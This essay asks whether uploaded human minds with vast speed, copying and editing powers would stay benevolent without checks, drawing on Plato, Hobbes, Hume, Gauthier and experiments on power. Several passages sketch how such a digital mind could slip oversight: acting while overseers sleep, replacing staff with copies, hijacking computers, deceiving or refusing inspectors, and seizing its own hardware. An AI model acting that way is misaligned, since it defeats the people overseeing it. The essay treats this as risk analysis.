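# Whether uploaded humans with vast power and speed would stay benevolent

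## Uploaded humans and the powers they would have

An uploaded human, or upload, is a particular person's mind running as software. Researchers would make one by whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into a computer model in enough detail to reproduce the person's thought and behavior. Nobody has done this with a human, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the idea since the 1990s because an upload could gain more power than any person in history.

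The worry is about unchecked power, which is the ability to impose one's will on people who cannot resist, punish or remove whoever holds it. Most people behave decently most of the time, but they are answerable to neighbors, employers, courts and voters, and we cannot tell from their good behavior alone how much of it depends on those checks. Benevolence is a stable concern for the interests of others that still guides people's behavior when they could harm others without consequences to themselves. An upload with unchecked power would need benevolence because nothing else would restrain it.

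The answer also matters for choosing between uploads and de novo AI, which developers design and train from scratch, without copying a particular human brain. Some researchers have hoped that uploads would be safer holders of power because they would start with human values. It is harder to say whether uploads would also be safer than aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals and conduct match what its makers, or people generally, would want on reflection.

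### Scan, model, run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers would emulate a brain. While the subject is alive, they record how the neurons behave. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, photograph each slice under an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron through the stack. This yields a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modelers then write equations for when each neuron fires and how strongly it affects its neighbors, and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings. Finally, a computer runs the model, feeds it sights and sounds from a real or simulated body, and turns its output into speech or movement.

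Zanichelli and colleagues separate emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it is missing. This difference matters for benevolence because almost nobody's diary covers having absolute power over others. If a program had learned only a person's habits, its behavior in that situation would be a guess at what the person would do.

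By late 2026 this work had reached the fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, presented the largest complete wiring diagram so far, covering the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. It has over 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had mapped about one cubic millimeter of the human brain in full detail, less than a millionth of the whole, and had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to a simulated body, and the virtual fly made its way to food, stopped to groom, and ate. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result a real uploaded animal with 91 percent behavior accuracy, though one that cannot form long-term memories. Eon Systems'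 technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious. It reports that the team chose by hand how brain signals steer the body, that the walking controllers had been trained beforehand to imitate real flies, that vision barely affects what the fly does, and that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that full fly and zebrafish emulations were three to eight years away, and a human one a few decades away.

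### What an upload could do that no ruler could

Suppose the engineering succeeds, and an upload thinks and decides just as the original person did. It would still differ from every past ruler in four ways: it could think faster, it could be copied, it could be edited, and it would not die a natural death. Andregg gives all of these except copying as reasons to want uploading.

Speed is the easiest to put in numbers. The speed-up factor is the number of subjective hours an upload lives through in one hour of outside time, so subjective time is simply outside time multiplied by the factor. At a factor of 1,000:

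| Outside time | Time for the upload |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds (a spoken sentence) | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 hour | about 42 days |
| 8 hours (a night's sleep) | about 11 months |
| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

Courts, elections and newspapers take time to work, and an upload at this speed would have most of a subjective year to act while its overseers slept for one night. A much smaller speedup would also matter. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

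The factor of 1,000 is an assumption, though a common one. Whole minds would not gain the billionfold speed advantage that Andregg notes transistors have over neurons. A brain does an enormous number of things at once, and a computer has to split that work among many processors that wait for one another. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, if a fraction *f* of a program's work can run in parallel, *n* processors run it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one does. If *f* is 0.99, adding processors can never make the program more than 100 times as fast. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power, now limit simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain.

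An upload that could copy itself would depend less on other people than a human dictator does. A dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order or join a plot. An upload could fill those posts with copies of itself. Sotala observes that raising and training a person takes two or three decades, while a copied mind needs only hardware and has its skills and loyalties from the start. Closely related copies might even form a superorganism, a group that acts as one agent and whose members will sacrifice themselves for it. Hardware would also limit copying, however. Sotala estimates that a digital mind as good at hijacking computers as the best malware writers of 2012 could run 12,000 copies of itself, but this assumes future home computers and a mind that needs only 10 trillion operations a second. The likely range Sotala quotes for uploads starts at 100,000 times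 that, in which case the same stolen machines could not run even one upload at normal speed. The first uploads would therefore probably have to answer to whoever owned the data centers they ran on.

An upload is also a file, so its owner can save it, change it and restore it. Sotala describes edits that mimic drugs or brain surgery, and a simpler method in which the owner saves a worker who is rested and keen, runs a copy until it tires, deletes the copy, and starts again from the saved version. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon remarked that a "Big Brother" could use the same method to keep someone's goals from changing. Restoring a saved version could undo a ruler's moral decline, but it could also undo a change for the better.

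Death has ended many tyrannies that nothing else could end. An upload would not age, although someone could still delete it or destroy its machines. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that digital people could therefore lock in their values for very long periods, and in the worst case lock in a stable totalitarian state. Salamon saw a benefit in the same fact, since minds that expect to live indefinitely may take fewer risks and look further ahead. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a century in office as 100,000 years, and nobody has ever observed a human character over more than about 120.

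### Why the question arose

Salamon, whose interest was in AI safety, asked in the talk whether the world would handle the arrival of powerful AI better if whole brain emulation came first. Uploads appealed as a "relatively known quantity" because they would have human values, whereas designers of de novo AI would have to specify values from nothing and might get them badly wrong. Salamon imagined a project that reaches emulation four years before its rivals, the same lead the United States had with the atomic bomb. If its uploads ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand subjective years to work out how to build AI safely.

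The plan depends on the uploads' character. They would have to stay trustworthy for nearly as long as people have had writing, while nobody outside could keep up with what they were doing. Salamon acknowledged the difficulty by qualifying the remark that uploads would care about the rest of us with a "maybe" and a picture of marching soldiers.

AI has since advanced far faster than brain emulation, so the order of arrival that Salamon hoped for now looks unlikely. Salamon also mentioned another route, in which a partly controlled AI develops emulation. If that happens, emulation may arrive much sooner than forecasts based on the present pace of neuroscience suggest, and what uploads would do with power could become a practical question sooner than the Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades.

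The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the 80,000 Hours profile adapts its points from that book. An emulation of a whole brain would probably have motives like those of the original, which no one can promise for other kinds of AI. But humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel", and a good copy would include their aggression and appetite for power as well as their sympathy. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the same chapter, adds that preserving a person's values might require a more exact copy than producing an upload that can do useful work.

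Andregg writes that an upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". That may well be true, and it would reassure the person who was uploaded, but whether it would reassure anyone else depends on that person's character.

### Five ways benevolence could fail

An uploaded human may never have been benevolent. Someone may treat others well for a lifetime because they would face consequences for treating them badly, and may sincerely mistake this for kindness. The upload would have the same disposition but no longer face those consequences, so it could begin to do harm without having changed. Choosing a widely admired person reduces this risk but does not remove it, because that person also earned their reputation under ordinary checks. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, consider copying an exemplary mind such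 as Gandhi's and caution that simply copying a human brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths.

An uploaded human who sincerely cared about others might be corrupted by power. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* lists among the dangers that a sped-up emulation might amass a great deal of power, which has tended to corrupt humans. The page gives no evidence for that tendency, and how strong it is, and in whom, are empirical questions. Such corruption is one form of value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not have endorsed.

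An upload could also lose its benevolence by editing its own mind, even if it meant no harm. Sotala imagines an upload that relieves its distress over friends' deaths by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive. Afterwards it may not want to fix the error. An uploaded ruler who has to make painful decisions about other people might likewise dull its guilt just to work better, and later see no reason to restore it.

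If uploads can be copied, a population of them can lose its benevolence without any single mind getting worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 copies of a decent person have become slightly more ruthless than the rest through different experiences. If those 10 win more contracts or computing power, and so double in number every month while the others hold steady, the ruthless copies will be the majority after seven months. Sotala reports a similar argument by the economist Robin Hanson that employers would keep copying whichever mind would work for the lowest wage until they needed no more workers of that type.

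Finally, an upload could remain generous and fair toward other uploads but gradually stop caring about biological people, who would need nearly three hours of its time to finish a sentence. Uploads would find this failure hard to notice because they would still pass every test of goodness they applied to one another.

### Corruption and selection

People who say that power corrupts often confuse two effects. Suppose that one in ten of a company's employees is a bully, but one in two of its managers is. Either effect could produce these proportions. Promotion may have made ordinary people worse. That would be a corruption effect, a change for the worse in a person caused by holding power. Or bullies may push harder for promotion, get it more often, and behave as managers exactly as they did before. That would be a selection effect, a difference between powerful people and others that arises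 because certain kinds of people seek or win power.

If powerful people behave badly mostly because people prone to bad conduct are more likely to gain power, then it matters a great deal who gets uploaded, and the most likely early candidates (those who volunteer, pay, or own the laboratory) are a worrying group. If they behave badly mostly because power corrupts them, choosing a kind person only delays the problem, and safety has to come from limiting what any upload can do.

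A company could test whether power changes people or whether certain kinds of people seek it by choosing its next managers by lot, then comparing changes in their behavior with changes in the behavior of employees who were not chosen. Psychologists can do roughly this in a laboratory, with small amounts of power and small stakes. Societies have almost never chosen rulers this way, although hereditary rulers come closer than most, since an heir does not have to want the throne to get it.

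## The Ring of Gyges and justice without accountability

Philosophers asked what people would do without accountability long before psychologists could test it. The best-known version is in Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, where Plato's brother Glaucon tells a story about a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. After an earthquake opens the ground, the shepherd climbs down and finds a hollow bronze horse. Inside is a larger-than-human corpse wearing only a gold ring, which he takes. Later, at a meeting of shepherds, he happens to turn the ring's setting toward his palm and becomes invisible. When he turns it back, he reappears. After testing the ring several times, he gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, where he seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

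The shepherd got his power by luck, so the story is not about people who seek power. Glaucon thinks the ring lets people act safely on desires they already had, rather than corrupting them.

### Glaucon's argument

Glaucon does not hold this view himself. He presents it as common opinion because he wants Socrates, the main speaker of the dialogue, to refute it. It runs as follows:

1. Doing wrong is good for the person who does it, and suffering wrong is bad, but suffering it is worse than doing it is good.
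2. People who have experienced both, and who cannot do wrong without also suffering it, agree to do neither. Their agreement is the origin of law and justice. It is a compromise between the best outcome, which is to do wrong and escape punishment, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate.
3. Anyone strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to accept the compromise.
4. Suppose there were two rings, and a just man put on one and an unjust man the other. Both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they pleased.
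5. People are therefore just only because they have to be.

Glaucon then asks which man is happier. For a fair comparison, he says, the unjust man must be so skilled that everyone thinks him just. The just man must be thought unjust until he dies, because otherwise we could not tell whether he loved justice or the honors it brings.

The claim about the two rings is the weak point. Glaucon supports it only by saying that nobody can imagine a man with an "iron nature" who would resist, which is evidence only of what his listeners find believable. His account of how justice began doesn't support the claim either. A rule that people first adopted for protection can outlast that purpose, because parents teach it to children who grow up disliking theft for its own sake.

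### Socrates' reply

Socrates takes most of the dialogue to answer. In Book IV he divides the soul into reason, spirit (the source of anger and the love of honor) and appetite. A person is just when reason governs and spirit and appetite keep to their own work. On this account, justice is a kind of health of the soul, so an invisible thief ruins his own soul even if he is never caught.

Book IX applies this to the tyrant, who can do as he likes. McAleer, in *The Republic's Second Question Answered*, explains why Socrates thinks such a man is wretched. However much the tyrant gets, he wants more. He has no friends, because friendship requires him to accept someone as an equal and care about their good, and he does neither. Socrates also imagines a god carrying a man and his fifty slaves into a wilderness where no free neighbor could help him. The man would live in terror and begin to flatter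 his slaves, and Socrates thinks tyrants live this way all the time.

Two more arguments are meant to show that the just life is also more pleasant. The first is that only philosophers have tasted all three pleasures of learning, honor and appetite, so we should trust their preference for learning. McAleer doubts that philosophers, whom the dialogue describes as slandered, know much about being honored. The second is that learning fills the soul with things that are more real than food or praise. McAleer calls this argument precarious because it assumes Plato's theory of Forms, the perfect originals that ordinary things only resemble. In Book X Socrates returns to the ring and concludes that a soul should act justly whether or not it has one. He waits until then to ask Glaucon to let just people have their good reputation back.

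Socrates may have changed the subject. Glaucon asked about ordinary justice, which means not stealing, killing or breaking promises, and Socrates answered with an account of inner order. He still has to show that a person with an orderly soul would not commit ordinary wrongs. In Book IV he says that such a person would never rob a temple or betray a friend, and Glaucon simply agrees. But a disciplined conqueror who controls his appetites and plans decades ahead also seems to be ruled by reason. Plato could reply that anyone truly ruled by reason loves the good and so would not conquer. But then other people's safety depends on that love of the good, and an orderly mind without it would not protect them. Socrates's argument is therefore good for wrongdoers ruled by their appetites but much weaker for others.

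Much of the tyrant's misery also comes from weakness. He is afraid because his slaves could kill him, and lonely because everyone around him is a subject. An upload with backups would have less to fear, and it could enjoy the company of its own copies while mistreating everyone else.

### Hobbes's Foole

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wanted a reason to be just that would move someone who didn't care about the state of his soul. In *Leviathan* (1651), he starts from the fact that people are roughly equal in power, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Without a government, they live in a state of war. Hobbes defines justice as keeping covenants, or binding agreements. People escape the war by making covenants and setting up a power that can punish anyone who breaks them.

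In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a later chapter of the book, Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people call it unjust to break a covenant, but he asks why he should not break one when he would benefit, especially if the benefit were so large that he could ignore other people's blame and their power. An upload that could seize unchecked power would have a chance at exactly this benefit.

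Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenants shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so others will accept him as an ally only by mistake, which he cannot count on. If he gets away with it, he was lucky, but the gamble was still unreasonable. Someone who seizes a throne by rebellion takes the same kind of gamble and also teaches others how to overthrow him.

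Hobbes's reply depends on how much a man's allies are worth to him and how long he expects to have them. Suppose they are worth 1 unit a year to him, and a betrayal would gain him 10 units at once but lose him all his allies for good. He gains from betrayal only if he expects fewer than ten more years with them. A long life therefore makes the reply stronger, and an upload that expected to live for millennia would have an excellent reason not to betray anyone it needed. But a long life gives it no such reason if its allies are worth nothing to it. An upload whose copies did its work would not need us as allies or fear us as enemies, and it might be able to calculate in advance that its rebellion would succeed.

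Hobbes also thought a man who avoids wrongdoing out of fear remains unrighteous, because advantage shapes his will. A righteous man has a certain "nobleness or gallantness of courage" and scorns to owe his contentment to fraud. This motive does not depend on allies or punishment, but Hobbes thought it too rare to rely on.

### Hume's sensible knave

A hundred years later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), described a cleverer opponent, the sensible knave. The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and is honest nearly all the time. He cheats only when cheating would profit him and do no noticeable damage to society.

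Hume admits that a man who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. He warns that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often meet a temptation too big to resist, give themselves away and lose everyone's trust for good. That warning would not deter an upload that needed nobody's trust. But Hume also says that honest people feel an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh. Even a knave who is never caught has, in Hume's view, traded the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The ring would not prevent this loss, since it does not depend on a witness, but it is a loss only to people who value their own integrity. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume fully answers the knave. Hume may still be right about honest people, and an upload made from one of them would begin with the same aversion.

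An upload might not keep that aversion forever. Earlier in the *Conclusion*, Hume traces much of the strength of conscience to the love of fame. Constantly imagining how we look to others keeps our sense of right and wrong alive. We want to think well of ourselves, but we are unsure of our own judgment, so we rely on other people's approval to support it. If Hume is right, someone who put on the ring would still be honest the next day. But after years without a critic who dared to speak, that person might have just as much self-respect while deserving much less. For a fast upload, those years could pass within a few of our days.

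Hume describes an even closer parallel to uploads and biological people in *Of Justice*, an earlier section of the *Enquiry*. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity but, strictly speaking, no justice, and they could own nothing without our permission. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, identifies the missing condition for justice as a "rough equality of power", without which only the compassion of the strong protects the weak.

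Hume's example shows how weak this protection may be. He writes that Europeans were tempted to imagine that they stood this far above the Indians, and that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in treating them. The Indians were in fact quite able to resist, but the Europeans' belief in their own superiority was enough to make their compassion fail.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

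The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even a selfish person has reason not to be a knave. In *Three against Justice* (1982), he grouped the Foole, the knave and Plato's shepherd together, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he set out to defeat skeptics of their kind. As MacIntosh summarizes the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become disposed to act morally toward people who share the disposition, because this brings the greatest benefit one can get from dealing with them. Once someone has acquired the disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when they would gain more by cheating. Gauthier calls such a person a constrained maximizer.

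Suppose that two strangers get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they do not. A cheat who fools a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the victim with 0. Half the population are constrained maximizers and half are cheats. Constrained maximizers recognize and cooperate with each other 80 percent of the time, and they mistake a cheat for one of their own 10 percent of the time. Their average payoffs are:

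- constrained maximizer: ½(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) + ½(0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.35
- cheat: ½(0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) + ½(1) = 1.10

Honesty is the better strategy only if cheats fool honest people less than about 27 percent of the time. If they succeed 40 percent of the time, the constrained maximizer's average falls to 1.20 and the cheat's rises to 1.40. The argument therefore works only if people can judge one another's characters fairly well. A fast upload could rehearse everything it told us, and could probably fool almost anyone. Inspectors might learn more from its files than from a human face, but an upload with unchecked power could refuse the inspection.

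The problem would remain even if the upload were perfectly honest about its character. A constrained maximizer holds back only when cooperation brings it more than it could get without cooperating. If the upload could take 2.5 by force, an offer of 2 would give it no reason to cooperate, so it could take everything we have and still be a constrained maximizer.

Gauthier does require that nobody come to the bargain with gains made by worsening the position of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that he needs this rule because people will not reliably keep an agreement that began in coercion. An upload that did not care whether we kept our side would have no use for the rule. In 2013 Gauthier revised the theory so that each party's share depends on a fraction:

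(what the party gets − what it would get with none of the benefits of cooperation) ÷ (what it would get with all of them − what it would get with none)

If an upload gains nothing by cooperating with us, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. The same difficulty arises today. The encyclopedia reports the objection that such theories threaten to leave severely disabled people, the global poor and animals outside justice, because the theories protect only those who can contribute something or make trouble.

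### Having a reason and acting on it

Hobbes and Gauthier tried to show that people have a reason to be just. Whether people would be just if nobody could hold them to account is a separate question, but Glaucon conflates the two. He predicts that everyone would misuse the ring, and in the same speech he has the defender of injustice say that they would be right to do so.

A thought experiment suits the question about reasons because real wrongdoing nearly always carries some risk, so we cannot easily tell whether that risk is our only reason to avoid it. Glaucon removes the risk by stipulation and asks what reasons are left. It does not matter that no such rings exist. If we consider only self-interest, little or nothing may be left, but that does not show there are no other reasons. *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, an essay on the treatment of animals, distinguishes a rational contract for mutual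 advantage from what can withstand impartial appraisal. Young children cannot offer us a bargain or punish us, yet hardly anyone concludes that we may treat them as we like.

The story describes an experiment in which a person stays the same but no longer faces consequences, but it isn't evidence of what people would actually do. Psychologists have since measured how people behave when they are anonymous, though for much smaller prizes than a kingdom. One honest wearer of the ring would refute Glaucon's claim that everyone would use it to act unjustly, but would be little evidence of how common such people are.

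Uploads with unchecked power might still be just out of sympathy or habit, even though Hobbes's and Gauthier's arguments give them no selfish reason to be. But if one stopped caring about us, we could not persuade it to treat us justly by appealing to its interests.

### Which motives an upload would keep

Justice from need is treating others well because one depends on them, or because they are watching or could punish. Justice from motive is treating them well because one cares about them or about doing right. The two look alike in ordinary life, and most people probably act from a mixture of both.

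| Motive for treating people well | What it depends on | With unchecked power |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Someone able to punish | Disappears |
| Profitable exchange | Needing what others supply | Disappears |
| Wish for a good name | Other people's opinions | May survive, but forced praise could satisfy it |
| Self-respect | A conscience, and perhaps honest critics | Survives at first |
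| Care for people themselves | Their welfare mattering to the upload | Survives unless the upload itself changes |

Only care for other people is benevolence in the full sense. Self-respect can produce much of the same behavior for a while, and the other motives only look like benevolence as long as the checks hold. An early upload that depended on someone else's data center would have every motive in the table, so its good behavior would be little evidence of how it would act after taking control of its own hardware.

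The wish for a good name is harder to classify, because the ring hides the shepherd, while an upload might act in plain sight and be too strong to stop. An upload that wanted our admiration might treat us well to earn it, but it might also punish critics until it heard only praise.

Glaucon's comparison suggests what evidence to look for in a person before uploading them. His just man does right even though everyone thinks he is wicked. Someone who lost friends and reputation by keeping a promise or protecting a stranger has given better evidence of benevolence than a celebrated donor has, though it is not conclusive.

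An upload that cared about people's welfare might still not be a just ruler. Hume thought compassion required us to be gentle with creatures too weak to resist us, but that such creatures had no rights. A kind upload might keep biological people safe, healthy and entertained, and still take their property or overrule their votes whenever it believed it knew better. To be just, it would also have to respect the rights of people who couldn't enforce them.

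## Experiments that give people power over others

Psychologists can randomly assign some people more control over others and some people less, then compare how the two groups behave, though nobody can test Glaucon's ring in full. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups cannot be a selection effect.

Even if people behave worse when given power, the power may not have corrupted them. Suppose someone would not cheat a stranger for $5 but would for $500. If an experimenter gives this person the power to take $500, they will cheat, although their character has not changed. We cannot tell from many of the experiments whether power changed people or only gave them more to gain.

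### The approach-inhibition theory

Most of this research tests the approach-inhibition theory of power, which the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. They assumed that people have one system that moves them toward rewards and another that makes them pause and look for danger. Power brings rewards and removes obstacles, so it activates the approach system. People without power face more threats, punishments and limits, which activate the inhibition system. The theory predicts:

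| | People with more power | People with less power |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | More positive | More negative |
| Attention | Rewards | Threats, and what other people want |
| Thinking | Fast and automatic | Slow and careful |
| Behavior | Unrestrained | Hesitant |

This doesn't mean that power makes people cruel, since an unrestrained person acts on generous impulses as well as spiteful ones. But Keltner and colleagues also predicted that powerful people would more often treat others as means to their own ends and break social norms. They expected accountability to affect how strong these tendencies are.

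### Remembering power

The cheapest way to study power is to have half the participants write about a time when they had power over someone, and the other half about a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then does the same task. In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2013) criticized methods like this because participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Remembering power may also differ from having it, and the tasks rarely involve much money.

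In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues used such methods to test whether power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. In one experiment, participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those in the high-power group were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backward to anyone facing them.

In another experiment, 42 students imagined eating a bad meal with a colleague at a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm. They rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend at 3.74 on average, where higher numbers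 mean more sincere, compared with 4.84 for students who had recalled being powerless. The difference is 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

The result did not hold up when *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the email experiment with 2,969 people from 20 universities and an online sample. The two groups averaged 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The high-power average was almost exactly what Galinsky and colleagues had found, but the low-power average was a full point lower than in their study. The original result therefore probably came from chance variation among the twenty or so students who had recalled being powerless.

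Ebersole and colleagues did not repeat the drawing task, but Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk did, in person and online, in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (2017). Only their American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that power made no difference, so their data are consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

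When we watch someone move, the brain areas that control our own movements also become slightly active, which researchers call motor resonance. Hogeveen and colleagues measured this activity with magnetic pulses and found less of it in people who had recalled having power than in people who had recalled lacking it. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) suggests that this may help explain why powerful and powerless people respond to each other so differently. But a weaker response to someone's movements is not the same as indifference to their suffering, and the experiment relies on the same method as the email study.

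These experiments give us little reason to think that a brief feeling of power stops people from understanding others. They did not test what people do when they can profit from power.

### Controlling other people's pay

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real control over other people's money. They used versions of the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide money with another.

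For their first experiment they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and appointed 162 of them leaders at random. The rest were followers. Each leader made a single anonymous decision about pay for themselves and their followers, who were sitting in the same room. By default the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190, and leaders could change this as follows:

| Option | Leader | Follower, if there is one | Each follower, if there are three |
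|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | −10 | +20 | +20 |
| Antisocial | +50 | −60 | −20 |
| Very antisocial | +150 | −180 | −60 |

Leaders did not see the labels "prosocial" and "antisocial". Under both antisocial options, the followers together lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained, so the group ended up poorer. Bendahan and colleagues varied leaders' power by giving them either one follower or three, and by giving only some of them the very antisocial option.

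Among leaders with one follower and no very antisocial option, 39 percent chose to take from the follower. The figure was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the very antisocial option, and 78 percent with both.

Bendahan and colleagues explain the increase with a formula for how satisfied a leader is with a choice:

satisfaction = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the leader's starting pay, *x* is how far the leader goes in taking from others, and *l* is what the leader gains from each step. The social norm allows *n* steps, and each step beyond that causes discomfort *c*(*p*), which depends on the leader's power *p*. The leader breaks the norm if *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). Bendahan and colleagues think *c* falls as *p* rises, which would be a true corruption effect because power would make wrongdoing feel less bad.

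But the same results could have come from people who had not changed. Suppose that breaking the norm feels as bad to someone as losing 100 points, however much they take. They will refuse to do it for 50 points but agree for 150, so the extra option will make them behave worse without making them less scrupulous. The extra followers raise a similar problem because they spread the damage. To gain 50 points, a leader with one follower must take 60 from that person, while a leader with three takes only 20 from each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing each follower less harm.

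### Fifteen decisions in a row

The second experiment involved 240 students and followed 168 of them through 15 decisions as leaders. Some weeks beforehand, the students had completed personality questionnaires, including one on honesty, and given saliva samples to have their testosterone measured. Just before the game, everyone said what a responsible leader should choose. About 81 percent said the default, 16 percent the prosocial option, and 3 percent the antisocial one. The researchers announced the results, so every leader knew the norm, and nearly all had just endorsed it.

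All leaders began with one follower and no very antisocial option. After five decisions, 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten they got the very antisocial option as well. The other 96 carried on as before. The table gives the estimated percentage of leaders who made an antisocial choice every time in each set of five decisions:

| | Decisions 1–5 | Decisions 6–10 | Decisions 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
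| Leaders whose power grew | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders whose power stayed the same | 14% | 13% | 15% |

The difference is even clearer among leaders who had rejected the antisocial option in the poll. In the last ten decisions, 47 percent of those with constant power never made an antisocial choice, compared with 19 percent of those whose power grew.

This is the best evidence in the field that more power leads to worse behavior, because the researchers assigned power at random and used real money. But much of the bad behavior needed no extra power. More than half of the leaders with constant power broke their own standard at least once when they had a single follower and no fear of being found out. Adding followers had little effect by itself. The rise from 20 to 25 percent could plausibly be chance, and the clear jump came with the very antisocial option, which tripled what a leader could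 gain from one decision.

People who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start. But as their power grew, their behavior got worse no more slowly than other people's, and Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty "did not shield leaders from corruption". This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make uploads safe by choosing honest people, but the experiment had only 72 leaders whose power grew, so it could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. And even if honest and dishonest people get worse at the same rate, the honest ones may still behave better at the end.

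Power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on leaders with low testosterone. The researchers measured testosterone but did not change it, so something correlated with it could explain the difference.

### A partial replication

Four years later, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the one-decision experiment with 149 leaders and nearly the same payoffs in *Does power corrupt the mind?* They added a test of moral reasoning, which the leaders took after learning how much power they had but before using it. The leaders read three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. A high score means someone puts justice and the common good ahead of self-interest, approval or rules.

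Leaders with three followers scored almost 7 points lower than leaders with one on a test of reasoning about dilemmas, even though the dilemmas had nothing to do with the game. The average score was 39. Yet these leaders did not go on to make more selfish choices. Leaders with the very antisocial option did, but they reasoned about the dilemmas no differently from anyone else.

Giurge and colleagues used a selfishness scale that rates the prosocial option as one step more selfish than the default, which makes little sense, so it is better to compare the raw counts. These are the percentages of leaders who made an antisocial choice in the two experiments:

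| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, no very antisocial option | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, no very antisocial option | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, very antisocial option | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, very antisocial option | 78% | 47% |

The effect of having more followers disappeared, while the effect of having a more profitable way to take from them appeared again. Giurge and colleagues also found some signs that less principled reasoning led to more selfish choices. But the link shows up in only some of their statistical models and is no longer significant once they control for factors such as age and education.

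Giurge and colleagues left out of their analysis 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to keep people anonymous. When they put these leaders back, the extra option no longer had a significant effect on selfishness. They suggest that people may take less when they know whom they are taking from, but 14 people are far too few to establish this.

Both experiments therefore suggest that people take more when they can gain more by it. An upload with unchecked power would have more ways to gain by harming others than any ruler in history, so this finding is a reason for concern even if power doesn't change anyone's character.

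### Paying for power

The leaders in these experiments got their power by chance. Economists have also tested whether people will give something up to have power. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening found that people often kept the right to make a decision even when they would have earned more by handing it to someone else. These people may only have disliked having someone else decide for them, so in *Preferences for Power* (2020), Pikulina and Tergiman offered people control over another person's earnings that brought them no other benefit. A substantial fraction accepted lower pay to have that control.

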